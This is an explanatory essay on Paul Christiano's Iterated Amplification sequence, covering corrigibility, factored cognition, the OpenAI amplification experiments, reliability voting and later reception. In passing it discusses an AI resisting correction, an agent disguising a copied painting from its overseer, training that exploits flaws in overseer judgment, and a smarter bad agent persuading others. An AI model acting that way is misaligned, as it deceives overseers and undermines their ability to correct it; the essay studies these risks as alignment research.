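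Many researchers expected a capable AI to resist correction, because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal if nobody changes that goal. Christiano's answer starts from "act-based" agents, which serve their overseer's short-term preferences. Arthur is such an agent. If Hugh, the overseer, presses the off switch, Arthur turns off because that is what Hugh prefers at that moment. An AI that allowed corrections only because it shared Hugh's long-term values would be more fragile, since a slight difference in those values could lead it to work against him. Zhu's FAQ explained that Arthur needs only a vague understanding of Hugh. Christiano also thought that spotting a deception in a proposed plan was easier than inventing a good one.

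Christiano also explains in the essay why he bets that a somewhat corrigible agent would become more so. An AI that understands Hugh's preferences imperfectly still knows that Hugh would want it to understand them better, so it helps to improve its understanding and builds successors that do the same. Designers can therefore aim for "a broad basin of attraction" rather than an exact target. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. This matters for amplification because a team's values might drift a little in each round. If the drift is too small to destroy corrigibility, the team will keep trying to correct it.

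Later writers have disputed the claim on different grounds. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that corrigibility as researchers first conceived it has no basin of its own, but lets engineers keep fixing the AI's other properties. Max Harms expects an almost-corrigible AI to help people make it more so, but doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will make it corrigible to begin with. His objection seems to merit more attention than the ravine image encourages, because the ravine only helps an AI that is already in it.

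Yudkowsky worried that a principle that looks like corrigibility in a weak AI might have extreme and unforeseen results when a much more intelligent version reconsiders it. Christiano replied that people would supervise the AI's individual steps of reasoning, and it would pick up corrigibility as part of learning how to reason, rather than hold it as a principle to reconsider. He thought programmers could already write code that was reasonably likely to work, though they couldn't know that it would. He granted that the AI could fail to apply corrigibility in unfamiliar situations, as it could with anything else it learned, and that preventing such failures would take separate techniques.

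## The last three parts, on the scheme and its unsolved problems

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky relied on supervision and on separate techniques. The third part of the sequence shows how both fit into one training scheme, and the last two parts show how far he still was from having either.

The most general account of the scheme is "Benign model-free RL". Model-free reinforcement learning rewards an agent for good actions without having it plan with an explicit model of the world. On the contents page of *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano describes the post as a general outline into which people can put any algorithms they like for three jobs:

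- **Reward learning** turns the team's judgments into a reward for the next agent.
- **Amplification** builds the team.
- **Robustness** keeps the new agent from behaving terribly in situations its training didn't cover.

The outline is loose enough to fit many methods. A DeepMind researcher who had worked on a related proposal, recursive reward modeling, said it wasn't obvious what didn't count as amplification. Christiano answered that he had meant the concept as a tool for analysis and didn't want to claim the methods as his own. He thought people would probably end up training AI this way even if they never read his work. The outline appealed to him because it splits one hard problem into two that look easier, though he expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in one of the two, either amplification or distillation.

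### Two guests and a Go program

The third part opens with a guest post by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Habryka (2018), in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, called the post "very understandable and quite compelling" and asked to republish all of it on LessWrong. The DeepMind researcher also named it and OpenAI's paper on amplification as the clearest accounts of what Christiano was trying to do. Christiano came to prefer the name "iterated distillation and amplification", which he thought had come from some combination of Cotra and Daniel Dewey. This is probably why the core of his series begins with a post by someone else.

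According to its note, "Factored Cognition" was included because it contains "a very clear explanation of some of the key ideas". It is the transcript of a talk that Stuhlmüller, founder and president of the non-profit Ought, gave three times in spring 2018. Christiano was on Ought's board. The talk is about whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces, the part of the scheme that Christiano's critics doubted most.

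In Ought's setup, each person gets one question and a workspace for perhaps 15 minutes. They can take notes, reply, or pass sub-questions to other people, who see only what the question contains. A question can include pointers to larger objects. For example, someone asking why a character crashed a car can send a reference to the whole novel, and the person answering opens only the parts they need.

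Stuhlmüller pointed out that such a system can run any algorithm, so if it fails at a problem, that is because people working in short stretches couldn't come up with the right one. The hardest case in the talk is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader has spent weeks building up concepts by then, and Stuhlmüller wasn't sure how to replace that with written steps. Fifteen minutes is also less than the half hour that one of Christiano's commenters had already considered too short. In notes published with the transcript, Stuhlmüller conceded that there was "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the examples, which split up specific problems. Going far beyond human ability would require people to split up learning itself, which seems harder.

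Ought reported one small test in January 2020. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and never saw the review. Together they could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, which is encouraging but still far from the textbook case.

Shah saw a different advantage, which he described in the Alignment Newsletter's *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*. He noted that most training rewards results and leaves the AI to develop its own way of making decisions, whereas recorded workspaces could supply training data for the decisions themselves. He thought an AI that had learned the right way to decide would handle new situations much better.

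The last post of the third part, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go. The program learns to guess good moves quickly and to estimate who will win. Before each move, it uses those guesses to guide a search of 1,600 steps, which finds better moves than the guesses alone. It then trains its guesses to match the search's results, which improves later searches. The quick guess corresponds to Christiano's assistant, and the search corresponds to the team.

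The comparison makes the loop look practical, since something very like it had already beaten the best Go players. But the search optimizes only for winning, and Christiano wrote that using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. He needed a way for an agent to "think longer" that made it smarter without changing what it was trying to do. A commenter pointed out another difference. Every game of Go has a winner, even between two bad players, so the program always gets a signal from outside its own judgment. Christiano agreed that this made AlphaGo Zero better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said concern about stability was part of the motivation for OpenAI's experiments.

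Another reader, fig, complained in *fig's shortform* that Christiano had confused AlphaGo Zero with an earlier version. Christiano describes its search as using a "rollout", a game played through to the end to see who wins, but DeepMind had listed the absence of rollouts as one of AlphaGo Zero's distinguishing features. The complaint appears to be correct, though Christiano's comparison still holds. The error dates from October 2017, and the Forum republished it unchanged.

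### The OpenAI experiments

The fourth post of the third part is a link to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, in which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether the loop is stable when nobody tells the agent the right answers to the questions it is learning. They chose five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, so they could check the results, and replaced the human expert with a short program that could split each puzzle up.

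| Task | What the agent must find | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeating one shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times | Find where half the repeats take it, then do the same from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions | Find the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
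| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the answers | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a point's cluster | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network with 128 one-way links | Find the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

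Suppose the question is where an item lands after 40 shuffles. The expert asks the agent where it lands after 20, and then where an item starting from that position lands after 20 more. At first the agent answers at random, so its answers are useless. But the expert can work out two or three shuffles without help by looking up the effect of one shuffle at a time. The agent learns to copy those answers. With that help the expert can work out four to seven shuffles, the agent learns those too, and so on up to 63. A second network learns to imitate the expert, so the real expert has little to do.

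For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of agent directly on correct answers. Amplification performed about as well, but needed roughly twice the computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table. That saving would be very valuable if every example had to come from a paid human.

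The experiments show that the loop can progress from easy questions to hard ones without collapsing. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether humans can split up interesting real tasks, because each puzzle came with a known way to split it. The argument that people can do so rests on an analogy with organisations, which often outperform their members despite office politics that copies of an AI wouldn't have. A team of copies also doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten do only 10% better than one, the next agent still has something to learn.

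In the paper, the agent learns only the team's answers and may reach them by a completely different route. This can save time, because solving a problem whole is often quicker than solving it in pieces. But it also means that the careful steps people approved are gone by the time anyone uses the agent. Stuhlmüller raised the same issue in the notes to "Factored Cognition" and suggested looking inside the trained network to check that it had learned what the team meant to teach.

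In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called the paper his new favourite explanation of how iterated amplification works, but warned that it left out a lot of Christiano's thinking. This seems fair, because a reader who followed the advice on the contents page and concentrated on this post would learn the training method well but barely encounter corrigibility.

### The missing pieces

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* opens the fourth part by presenting the same three jobs as research problems. Christiano thought robustness was well understood but looked really hard, while reward learning seemed to him much closer to working. He couldn't tell how difficult amplification was, and called research on it "almost completely empty".

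He also set demanding standards for a solution. It should be secure, meaning that the AI never responds to a hostile input by actively trying to hurt people. It should keep working as the underlying learning methods improve. It should also be competitive with unsafe AI, with the share of resources used to keep systems aligned falling towards zero as they grow more powerful. Christiano admitted that this might be impossible. He argued that strict standards keep researchers honest, because it is too easy to decide that a vague plan will probably be OK.

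Readers disagreed about whether anyone could meet them. In 2017 Christiano had put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". A commenter under the AlphaGo Zero post was much more pessimistic about a narrow version of the scheme, which distils only by supervised learning that people can trust to be safe. The commenter gave a 5% chance that a lab could build a safe system of human-level generality in at most twice the time an unsafe one would take, 30% for ten times and 60% for a hundred times. Both sets of figures are guesses, but only Christiano's is compatible with his standard of competitiveness.

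"The reward engineering problem" assumes that the overseer is already smarter than the agent and asks how to reward it. The overseer could score each action, have the agent imitate the overseer, or let it infer the overseer's goals from behaviour. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* explains why being smarter isn't enough. If the agent's task is to make original art, it could copy an obscure painting with small changes, and an overseer who sees only the canvas, not how the agent made it, might never know. Shah considered this the strongest argument for being able to see inside AI systems. With imitation and inference, an agent that can't do what the overseer does may also behave strangely when it tries. Shah therefore favoured scoring actions directly, with methods that help the agent learn more from a small number of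 scores.

A commenter on the Forum added that the agent doesn't have to be plotting. Training favours whatever scores well, so it can settle on a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment, even though the agent never considers the overseer.

"Capability amplification" states the dispute about small pieces more precisely. One way of behaving is *reachable* from another if a chain of behaviours connects them, where amplifying each behaviour produces something at least as good as the next. An *obstruction* is a division of all behaviours into a lower set and a higher set such that amplifying a behaviour in the lower set never produces a match for anything in the higher one. A single obstruction would limit what the scheme could achieve. Yudkowsky's example of people who live for one day is a proposed obstruction. Christiano wanted researchers to look for others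 and then for procedures that overcome them.

The fourth part closes with "Learning with catastrophes", which is about training agents to avoid failures too serious to allow even once. An agent can perform very well on average and still do something disastrous in one case out of a million.

### Voting and its limits

The fifth part presents possible methods for addressing the same gaps. "Thoughts on reward engineering" deals with practical complications in turning human judgments into rewards. "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" covers three ways to prevent rare disasters: searching for inputs that make the agent misbehave and training on them, studying its inner workings, and proving mathematically that it stays within certain bounds. This list replaced an older one in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. According to a note there, Christiano had dropped the idea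 of relying on agreement among many models.

"Reliability amplification", an essay from October 2016, is about a problem that amplification creates. If a team combines ten pieces of work, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad piece spoils the result, the team fails about 9.6% of the time. Repeating this for a few rounds would make even a very reliable agent unreliable.

Engineers have a standard remedy, which is to do the work three times and take a majority vote. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

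3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, and a vote among three such votes takes it to about 0.23%.

This stops working when the errors aren't independent. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time because it always fails on one kind of question, three copies fail together and the rate stays at 10%. On questions where each copy is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 64.8%. Christiano avoided this problem by assuming that the process occasionally draws a bad agent at random and otherwise draws a good one, which behaves well on every input. A commenter reasonably asked why failures would arise that way, since one would expect particular inputs to trigger them, and the scheme's guarantee depends on the answer.

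Open-ended questions cause a different problem. Three good plans for a city may have nothing in common, so there may be no majority answer. Christiano would have three agents discuss the task, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. This works only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents can't judge one another's answers, the failure rate can't fall below 1%. A bad agent that is much smarter than the others could also persuade them to approve its proposal. And when a plan takes many steps, choosing one agent's first move may commit everyone to a plan that only that agent understands.

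Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the task, so every vote costs some ability. Christiano wrote the resulting trade-off as an inequality. Let amplification add Δ′ of ability while making failures R′ times as common, and let a vote cost Δ of ability while making them R times rarer. The two together can improve both ability and reliability if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if amplification makes failures ten times as common and each vote makes them 3.6 times rarer, as in the fall from 10% to 2.8%, then two votes more than offset the increase, because 3.6 × 3.6 is about 13. The scheme then makes progress if two votes reduce ability by less than one round of amplification adds. Christiano thought this condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He wrote that if it doesn't hold, cascading errors could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful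 aligned agent out of weak ones.

"Security amplification" addresses failures that voting can't fix, where an agent is safe on most inputs but a few reliably make it behave unsafely. It proposes combining agents so that such inputs become harder to find. In the series' last post, "Meta-execution", Christiano describes a design in which each worker handles only a small piece of the input and passes along pointers to the rest. Langlois had attacked this design in Christiano's 2018 contest.

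### Later standing

In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen wrote that many people considered Christiano's agenda the most complete in AI safety, but that nothing written about it was both complete and easy to understand. Nguyen wrote that the sequence could be "quite difficult to understand", while Cotra's post was easy but limited in scope. Nguyen had spent about four weeks on the subject in 2019, with no background in machine learning or AI safety, and published the result with Christiano's comments on part of it.

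The comments support the complaint. Nguyen thought the repeated loop might take anything from seconds to millennia, and Christiano explained that it runs alongside ordinary training and takes exactly as long as that training does. Nguyen also wrote that Christiano believed a corrigible AI must be aligned. Christiano replied that he didn't really think so, "though I may well have said it". LessWrong's topic page *Iterated Amplification* lists another guide, published three months later by Rafael Harth, who had found the first part confusing.

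In 2021 or later, a newcomer to alignment research noticed that many of the sequence's articles dated from 2018 and asked in a comment on the preface whether anyone was still pursuing the idea. Christiano replied that iterated amplification was a plausible way to train AI beyond human level, but was "still not really fleshed out". He had come to see two limits on it. An AI may know things that the team cannot draw out, however many questions it asks. The imagined tree of helpers can still be enormous compared with the human overseer, but its useful size seems to depend on how capable the AI models are. He had written about some of these problems before 2018, but did not know then whether they required small adjustments or a different algorithm.

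They led him to imitative generalization, which trains an AI to find explanations that people can use to make good predictions themselves. Christiano saw it as continuous with iterated amplification, with very similar assumptions and much the same upper limit, HCH. It didn't handle every case either, and he had moved on to the hardest ones.

The latest entry on the topic page is Peter Berggren's January 2025 proposal to apply the same kind of iteration to making AI systems interpretable. The March 2026 post for "IDA skeptics" instead returns to the second part and revives the 2014 idea of approval-directed agents.
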